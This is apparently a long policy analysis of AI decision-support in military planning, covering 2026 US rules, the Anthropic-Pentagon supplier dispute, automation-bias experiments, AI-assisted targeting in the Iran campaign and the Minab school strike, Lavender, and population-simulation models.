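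Neither proposal would help the port city much, because Rosen and Anderson-Samways concentrate on targets and lethal force, and CSIS concentrates on systems that direct lethal force. If a tool ranks the wrong district eleventh, many people could die even if no one uses a weapon on its advice.

### The case that existing rules are enough

Defenders of the current approach reply that decision-support systems need no special rule because the people who use them already have legal duties. Whatever tool produced the information, a commander must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. The official added that a human is always in the loop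 for critical operational decisions.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which apply to all AI capabilities, also support this position. They require personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the systems they use and to remain responsible for them. Each system must also have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested throughout its life. An officer who followed these principles would have asked whether anyone had tested the sentiment feed for use in ranking districts.

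Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that his team had written the directive to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about another revision, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work. The armed forces do have that incentive, but it is weaker for systems that give advice, because their failures are harder to notice than a missile missing its target. A headquarters may never discover that a forecast was wrong or that a better plan was missing from the list.

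Command responsibility is also limited because the law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who relies in good faith on a polished but mistaken estimate may have broken no rule, and the people who built the filter behind it may not have broken one either. Under existing law, someone can therefore be responsible for an order while no one is responsible for the quality of the analysis. US forces already had a duty to verify targets when they mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because of outdated data.

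The defenders are right that a new directive would repeat much of what the law and the ethical principles already require. But those rules lack detail on which outputs an officer must check, what the screen must show, and who is responsible for an input that several tools share.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, issued an AI strategy in January, directing the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One of its lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems, which may not do quite what their users intend. Hegseth also required suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang reads as a sign that the department would reconsider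 its earlier restraints.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year thereafter. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by early December. The directive's 2023 text is therefore still the best available guide to the rules, though it may soon be replaced.

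The memorandum may matter more for decision support than the directive, because it covers all AI in national security. It requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The port city's sentiment feed would fail this requirement, since nobody was monitoring what it dropped. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable, and it orders a general policy on AI in national security systems, standard testing methods and a training curriculum. These could supply the missing detail on advisory software, although some of it may be in a classified annex.

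The same memorandum withdrew its 2024 predecessor and the associated guidance. According to DiNapoli, that guidance had prohibited using AI to remove a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Because it covered "informing" those decisions, it was one of the few American rules to protect the human role in advice as well as in action.

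Critics expected the revisions to weaken safeguards. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* supports a modest revision because people now use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

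People on both sides of the argument support annual review. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months.

Congress has been working on its own rules. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways hope the framework will cover decision support. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what the phrase requires. According to Liang, covered systems would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

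NOTUS reports that the Senate draft would bar the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. This would extend the phrase from weapons to staff work, although the draft does not describe what such judgment would involve in planning. Its nuclear provision is narrower than the guidance the White House withdrew. It would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not mention using AI to inform that decision. The committee also left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Both were committee drafts in the summer, and the two chambers usually agree on a final text only at the end of the year.

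Any of these rules will need people to apply them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises a 14 October report on the Pentagon's responsible-AI work by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. As of February, the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. The coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said this was because the division was busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI.

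These numbers count staff posts and tasks, so they do not show that any particular system is unsafe, and individual services and programmes also do their own testing. But the findings weaken the argument that existing rules are enough, since three people cannot do much to apply general principles to a platform with more than 100,000 users. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would also cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would give that office more to do.

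### Whether a supplier may set limits

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides how the armed forces may use a commercial model. The Pentagon wanted to replace the contract's bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons with terms that allowed any lawful use. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a step that Liang calls unprecedented against a prominent American technology firm.

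Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that the law does not yet address, so it can be lawful and still threaten civil liberties. A supplier may also know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, especially when the customer's responsible-AI division has seven vacancies.

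The government's case rests on democratic authority and the risk of depending on a supplier. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say over a company's terms of service. A force that builds its planning around one model is also exposed if the supplier can alter it or switch it off. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, to protect it from decisions by chief executives.

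The courts have reached different results under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

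The government has the stronger argument about systems already in use. A commander in the middle of an evacuation should not have to wonder whether a supplier will withdraw the planning tool. The government's argument seems weaker when a company declines in advance to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, provided that the government knows the terms and can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon did buy elsewhere, and Palantir reported no operational impact. A supplier's limits are also a poor substitute for public rules, because they last only until the customer changes supplier.

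Anthropic's restrictions on weapons left staffs free to use Claude for ordinary decision support, such as summarising intelligence and drafting plans, and neither side disputed that use. The surveillance clause came closer to restricting such work, because mass surveillance consists largely of gathering and analysing data, and a system can do great harm at those stages without recommending anything.

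### Allies, the Red Cross and international declarations

America's allies have mostly written broad principles. NATO adopted six for military AI in 2021, including that people should remain accountable, be able to trace and explain how a system works, and be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover decision support as well as weapons, but each member decides how to apply them.

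Britain has set out more detailed procedures. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence rulebook from 2024, covers AI across the ministry's work and makes named senior officers responsible for its ethical use. A British headquarters could therefore find somebody accountable for the port city's sentiment feed, even though the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" concerns weapons. That officer still might not have noticed the dropped posts.

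The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. In its 2021 position, it calls for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. For AI that informs decisions, it asks that human judgment remain central wherever people's lives are at stake and that software support decision-makers without replacing them. This standard covers more of the port city case than the American directive does, since an evacuation order puts lives at stake. Compliance is also harder to test, because the commander who signed the faulty recommendation could sincerely claim that the software had only given support.

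Talks under the UN's conventional weapons treaty have focused on autonomous weapons for more than a decade without governments agreeing on a definition. Broader declarations also cover decision support. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It includes decision-support systems among military AI capabilities and calls for states to train personnel to recognise a system's limits and the risk of automation bias. In 2024, about 60 states backed a further set of principles at a summit in Seoul, though China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

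## Whether human review catches algorithmic errors

Most of these rules depend on a person noticing when software is wrong. Experiments show that people often miss such errors and sometimes overrule software that is right. Few of those experiments involved soldiers. The largest recent test of human review in war was the US campaign against Iran, and the evidence from it so far consists more of allegations than of data.

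### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or over-reliance on software, leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). The port city's commander made an error of commission by approving the recommendation to sail. A duty officer would make an error of omission by sending no patrol to the docks because the unrest warning tool gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject software's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

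In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of deferring to the automated settings.

In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. But the Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending, so some of the crew may have misread correct data rather than distrusted it.

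The two cases call for different remedies. Training crews to question their software might have saved the airmen, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to theirs. Sometimes a person should not intervene at all. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) uses this example to argue that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

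### Why accurate software is hard to check

Suppose software is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *h* of its wrong outputs but also spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Accuracy after review is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

which is higher than *a* only if *h*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The better the software, the more selective the reviewer has to be.

| Software's accuracy | Wrong outputs per 1,000 | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to correct a wrong output than to spoil a right one |
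|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 |

If an algorithm is 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer who wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct outputs must correct almost all of its errors to avoid lowering overall accuracy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reports a "dominance trap" of this sort with high-performing AI in seven clinical datasets. This calculation treats all errors as equal, though, and a reviewer who spoils ten trivial outputs but stops one disastrous order has still done well.

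Reviewers also tend to become less careful as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people who check accurate software seldom find an error. An officer who reviews 50 outputs a day finds about five errors a day if the software is 90 per cent accurate. At 99 per cent, the officer finds only about one every two days and might see none during a short exercise.

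More accurate software can still be the better choice when reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a system that is 90 per cent accurate makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 60, while a system that is 99 per cent accurate makes ten and reviewers catch only one. The more accurate system leaves nine errors instead of 40. But reviewers miss nine-tenths of its errors, so a safety plan that assumes they will catch most of them is wrong.

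### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues provide some of the only direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times without time pressure and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the first five, they could see enough to work out the answer. In some of the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

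After each first answer, participants usually received advice and could then change their answer. The advice varied in three ways:

- it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained
- the advice was right or wrong, at random

These combinations make eight conditions. In a ninth, participants learned that their team was unreachable, and their first answer stood.

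Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. The paper's summary tables put the rates at 14 and 23 per cent, but its text puts them at 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, and it does not explain why the two sets differ. By the figures in the text, cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to cadets, and civilians responded neither to how well it was tested nor to whether it was human.

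To measure bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets (516 rounds) | Civilians (1,592 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The percentages in the first row are low partly because the advice was right in about half of these rounds. Kahn and colleagues also ran a statistical model on only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The model predicts that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The cadets still made this error even though they could have checked the answer by eye.

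Kahn and colleagues conclude from the second row that both groups were far more prone to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. This probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already chosen the right answer and the advice merely agreed, so keeping that answer did not mean rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

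### How much the cadets' result shows

The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two choices. Someone who is guessing can reasonably follow advice from a system described as well tested, so some of the behaviour classed as bias in the study may have been sensible. The gap in bias between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

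The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and received a small course credit. They took the test three years after the civilians, by which time AI had become much more familiar. They knew more about AI than the civilians did and were more wary of it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians agreed by a wide margin. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the cadets' caution, but say they cannot prove it.

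The experiment did not recreate the conditions in which vigilance fades. The advice was right or wrong at random, so even the "extensively tested" algorithm was right only about half the time, and no participant worked with it for more than ten rounds. The experiment also measured only errors of commission. Participants always answered before receiving advice, so it could not test whether people miss problems when the software fails to alert them.

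Horowitz and Kahn ran the original study on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the 702 civilians. Overall, participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

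That curve measures reliance on advice, not bias, because switches to right and wrong advice count equally. Background in AI also did not predict which participants would follow wrong advice in the later comparison with the cadets. But if the curve does hold for soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could leave them at the point where trust is highest. Armed forces that rely on short courses, such as the Army's six-hour Maven course, should test for this.

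### People and AI together

A headquarters needs to know whether an officer using software does better than the officer alone, and whether the two together do better than the software alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI to answer both questions. They express each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of about 0.5 counts as a medium effect.

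People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The same team found the same pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. AI agents did most of the new analysis, including reading the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, and the agents may have made errors that it missed.

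The average combines tasks with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises it, pairs lost accuracy when making decisions and gained when creating content. They did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Approving or rejecting a recommended plan is a decision, the kind of task in which pairs did badly, while drafting a plan with software is closer to content creation. In the 2026 analysis, pairs also did better when they divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks, though this is only a correlation.

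For military advice, it would often be premature to leave each task to whichever party is better at it, as these results could suggest. The researchers could score the answers in their experiments, but a commander may not know whether people or software are better at forecasting unrest in a city where nobody has tried it before. A commander also can't assume that people will correct the software's errors in unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested this on three hard tasks, using cases unlike the AI's training data, and found that human-AI pairs did no better than the AI alone.

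### What helps a reviewer

One remedy is for the officer to reach a judgement before seeing the software's. If each is wrong in 10 per cent of two-way choices and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1 per cent of cases. They will disagree in 18 per cent, so the staff will know which cases to recheck. The two need separate sources, or they will share the same errors. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, report that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is a well-documented way to outperform both. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing advice, so the experiment can't show how much this step helped.

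Feedback also seems to help. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 studies and found that human-AI pairs tended to outperform the better of the two alone when people learned the right answer after each case (*g* = 0.12) and to fall short when they did not (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations may make wrong advice more persuasive until people learn how often the AI is wrong. The evidence is tentative, because only 24 results combined explanations with feedback and no study deliberately varied feedback.

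Feedback is scarce in war, where a staff may never learn whether a forecast was right or who was in a building. What staff do learn may soon be out of date, because the Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, considers follow-up more important than who decides. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

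Displaying the software's confidence is easy but has a weaker record, and it did not account for gains in the 2024 analysis. The cadets responded to a description of how well tested their adviser was, but in that experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Such labels can therefore change behaviour even when the labels are inaccurate, so a force should display a confidence figure only if it has checked the figure against results.

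A staff can also seed its everyday work with known errors. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Seeding gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, provides prompt feedback, and lets the commander estimate *h*, the share of errors caught. Neither the West Point study nor the nine-country study tested seeding, so the case for it in military analysis rests mainly on this reasoning. It would work only for the kinds of error that somebody has thought to plant.

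### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that Maven drafted courses of action in addition to its usual work of combining data and matching targets to strike units. Kane and Chaudhry put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, with an opening tempo more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

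The best-known figure is about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but accounts differ on what it counts. O'Connor reports that the two countries' forces struck that many. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly that many. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference matters for judging the reviewers, because if forces struck 1,000 targets, reviewers would have rejected almost none of 1,000 software proposals but two-thirds of 3,000. None of these accounts gives the number of rejections.

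On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, who came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented Central Command or Palantir, so their testimony is better read as expert warning than as evidence of how the reviews went. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target.

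That may be right, but the number of targets per day does not establish it. The average time available for each target is

*t* = *R* × *H* / *N*

where *R* is the number of reviewers, *H* is the hours each spends reviewing and *N* is the number of targets. The staffing figures below are invented, and *N* is 1,000 throughout.

| Reviewers | Hours each | Average reviewing time per target |
|---|---|---|
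| 20 | 12 | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 12 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 20 | 200, over several weeks | 4 hours |

The last row matters because targets may not have been reviewed on the day they were struck. Officials had been preparing possible Iranian targets for years. They also reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. A target could therefore have had hours of scrutiny or almost none. The pace could also become much faster. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven that puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets in a single day. At that rate, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each would have less than three minutes per target.

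Even the average review time can mislead, because a missile launcher in open desert may need a minute of review while a building in a town may need a day. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how reviewers divided their time among targets, what sources they consulted and how many targets they rejected.

Reviewers who carefully checked each target would also miss an error in the purpose of the whole list. Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with progress towards victory. In July, according to Axios, the head of Central Command told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued.

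### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other counts range up to 175. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by the Air Force Times. A Reuters investigation, republished in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had also had a public website for years.

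The US military had the information too. The Decoder reports that an intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but that nobody connected the record to the main targeting data. Officers at Central Command reportedly built the strike coordinates from an outdated entry without checking it against current images, according to Just Security.

The role of AI is much less clear. In March, US officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Sources gave a similar account in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, press reports on an unreleased Pentagon inquiry listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery among the causes. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of these reports, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated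 or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The building was a working school, as public information showed | Satellite images, the school's website and several investigations |
| US missiles hit it | Video of a Tomahawk striking the compound, and unnamed US officials; Washington had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September |
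| Central Command used Maven in the campaign | Public statements by Pentagon officials |
| Some staff relied on Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials describing the unreleased inquiry |
| Maven recommended the school as a target | A Bloomberg report, at odds with what officials said in March |
| A person made the final decision | The belief of David Petraeus, a retired general; no published record |

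The last two claims come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November. Some coverage overstates the evidence. For example, the headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, presents one contributing factor as the whole explanation, although the article lists several.

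If the September reports are right, the staff made an error of omission. They expected a warning, and when none came, they assumed the data were sound. That explanation fits both sides of the argument over whether people or AI were to blame. People failed to update or check the entry, but they may have skipped the check because they believed software was doing it. Palantir's reply suggests that the company and some of its users understood the software's purpose differently.

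As with the port city's ranked list, more time for review might not have helped on its own. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. A few minutes spent checking a separate source, such as a current photograph or a web search, would have been more likely to reveal the school.

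Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The added AI checks could work well if the new software searches sources that the targeting database leaves out, but they could repeat the mistake if officers assume a target is cleared because the software didn't flag it. Planting some outdated entries among the real ones would help Central Command find out which is happening.

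### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli military used the Lavender system in Gaza to search large databases for suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before approving a strike. The military denied that the software identifies militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

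Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions were made in seconds were probably incorrect. Relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. Nobody seriously disputes that Israel used the system in selecting targets, but how long the human checks took and what they involved remain contested, and outsiders have no records that could settle this.

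The 20-second review might have been the only check a name received, or a final confirmation after another analyst had spent a day on the case. The Iranian figures are ambiguous in the same way.

Kahn and colleagues' preferred explanation shifts responsibility to commanders, but it does not make review easier. Suppose a strict confidence threshold yields 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and a looser one yields 2,000, 400 of them wrong. The same reviewers working the same hours would have half as much time for each name and four times as many errors to find. A commander who loosens the threshold without adding reviewers therefore weakens the human check, even if every operator follows the procedure exactly.

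## Models of societies and populations

Nobody can check an estimate of how a city will respond to an evacuation order until the order has been issued. Armed forces have nevertheless paid researchers for about twenty years to build software that produces such estimates.

### What armed forces want to know

Planners mostly want to know how people will respond to something the force might do. Egeth, Klein and Schmorrow (2014), in *Sociocultural Behavior Sensemaking*, trace the American demand to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the wars that followed, in which troops needed to understand unfamiliar cultures and to anticipate and influence how people in them would behave. Interest also extends to governments. The US National Defense University's Senturion project, designed in 2005, tried to predict what foreign political leaders and factions would do, according to Koch (2018), in *Les données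 de la guerre. Big Data et algorithmes à usage militaire*.

Volkova (2026) describes a more ambitious current project in *Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment*. Its developers train simulated populations on public data from the Philippines, China and Taiwan for the US command in the Indo-Pacific. The system first creates simulated people with psychological profiles, cultural backgrounds and biases. It then writes messages to suit a planner's goals and audience, and releases them into the simulated population while AI agents distort, detect and rebut them. Finally, it analyses the responses and how opinions and emotions shifted, so that planners can revise their approach. The aim is to let planners test reactions to diplomatic signals, military posturing and economic coercion before trying any of them.

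### Three kinds of model

An agent-based model consists of many simulated people who follow simple rules, so its "agents" are much simpler than AI agents. For the port city, a programmer might place 10,000 residents on a street map and have each set out for the docks if they trust the force enough or if enough of their neighbours have left. The program advances the simulation a few minutes at a time, each time updating what each resident can see and applying the rules again. The modeller runs it many times with different random starting points and counts how often too many people reach the docks at once.

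Tiny changes to such models can sharply change their results, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. If one person in a crowd of 100 will push forward unprompted, another will push once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, all 100 end up pushing. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first person pushes, even though an observer who studied both crowds beforehand would have found them almost identical.

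A statistical model starts from past cases. The analyst collects earlier evacuations, chooses features that might matter, and has a program find the formula that best fits the results. An invented formula might be:

share who leave (%) = 20 + 0.5 × share who trust the authorities (%) + 15 if the order names a shelter

If half the residents trust the authorities, the formula gives 45 per cent without a named shelter and 60 per cent with one. But naming a shelter may not cause the 15-point difference. Authorities organised enough to name a shelter may also have sent buses, and if the buses made the difference, naming a shelter alone would achieve little.

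The newest kind of model uses silicon sampling, in which a language model answers questions as members of the population might. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested a version in which a program turns a survey respondent's details into a short life story, with sentences such as "I am female". The program then prompts the language model with the story, a survey question and a scale to get a numerical answer. It repeats this for every respondent and averages the answers. The port city's staff could use this method to ask thousands of simulated residents whether they would go to the docks tonight.

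An analyst can read the assumptions written into an agent-based model's rules and change one to see how the results differ. A language model's assumptions come from its training text, and even its developers cannot list them.

### How one assumption changes the chance of a clash

A very simple model could produce the 30 per cent chance of a clash at the docks. Suppose that between 2,000 and 6,000 residents set out in the first hour, with every number in that range equally likely, and that a clash follows whenever the crowd exceeds 4,800. That happens in 1,200 of the 4,000 possibilities, or 30 per cent.

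This version assumes that people decide alone. Some might instead follow a crowd, and others might turn back when they see one.

| Assumption about residents | Size of crowd | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 2,000 to 6,000 | 30% |
| One more person follows for every ten who set out | 2,200 to 6,600 | 41% |
| One in ten who set out sees the crowd and turns back | 1,800 to 5,400 | 17% |

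If the commander counts the harm of a clash as 50, the sea route stops being the better choice once the chance of a clash passes 34 per cent. One follower for every 25 people who set out is enough to raise the chance above that level.

A headcount from an earlier evacuation would not show which assumption is right. If 3,000 people came to the docks last time, all of them may have decided alone, about 2,730 may have set out and drawn 270 others along, or about 3,330 may have set out and 330 turned back. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask residents why they came or stayed away.

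### The American programmes and their critics

The largest American effort of this kind was the Human Social Culture Behavior Modeling Program, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense led from 2008 to 2013. One of its main goals was to give models to analysts, planners and operators. When it ended, Egeth and colleagues reported significant progress but called the field "still nascent", and wrote that the research in their book could enter active use with further investment. They were cautious even though they had reason to be generous, since one of them, Schmorrow, had managed the programme.

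The Human Terrain System, which began in 2005 or 2006 and officially ended in 2014, worked with units in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Koch, its data came from soldiers, anthropologists attached to the units, drones and intercepted communications. Software arranged the data in three layers: groups such as tribes and religions, the ties between individuals, and where those people lived. Commanders could then decide to detain or kill someone because of that person's position in a network the commanders judged hostile.

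Koch criticises the programmes for continuing even though they did not deliver the better decisions they promised, and for moving part of the responsibility for a killing from a human interpreter to a diagram with no author. The criticism about responsibility is relevant to any population model, because a commander who receives a finished estimate may not know that producing it required interpretation. The claim that the programmes failed to improve decisions is harder to assess, because Koch worked from Pentagon publications and engineers' papers, which are good evidence of what the programmes promised but weaker evidence of how they performed in the field.

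### Ground Truth

In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme to measure how well social-science methods work. DARPA's *Putting Social Science Modeling Through Its Paces* (2017) says social science can help military planners understand complex human behaviour, but DARPA's *Ground Truth* acknowledges that little is known about how accurate the field's models are. Nobody knows the true causes of behaviour in a real society, so a model can't be checked against them. DARPA therefore had four teams build simulated societies whose rules the teams had written down. One team simulated urban life, and the others simulated financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict.

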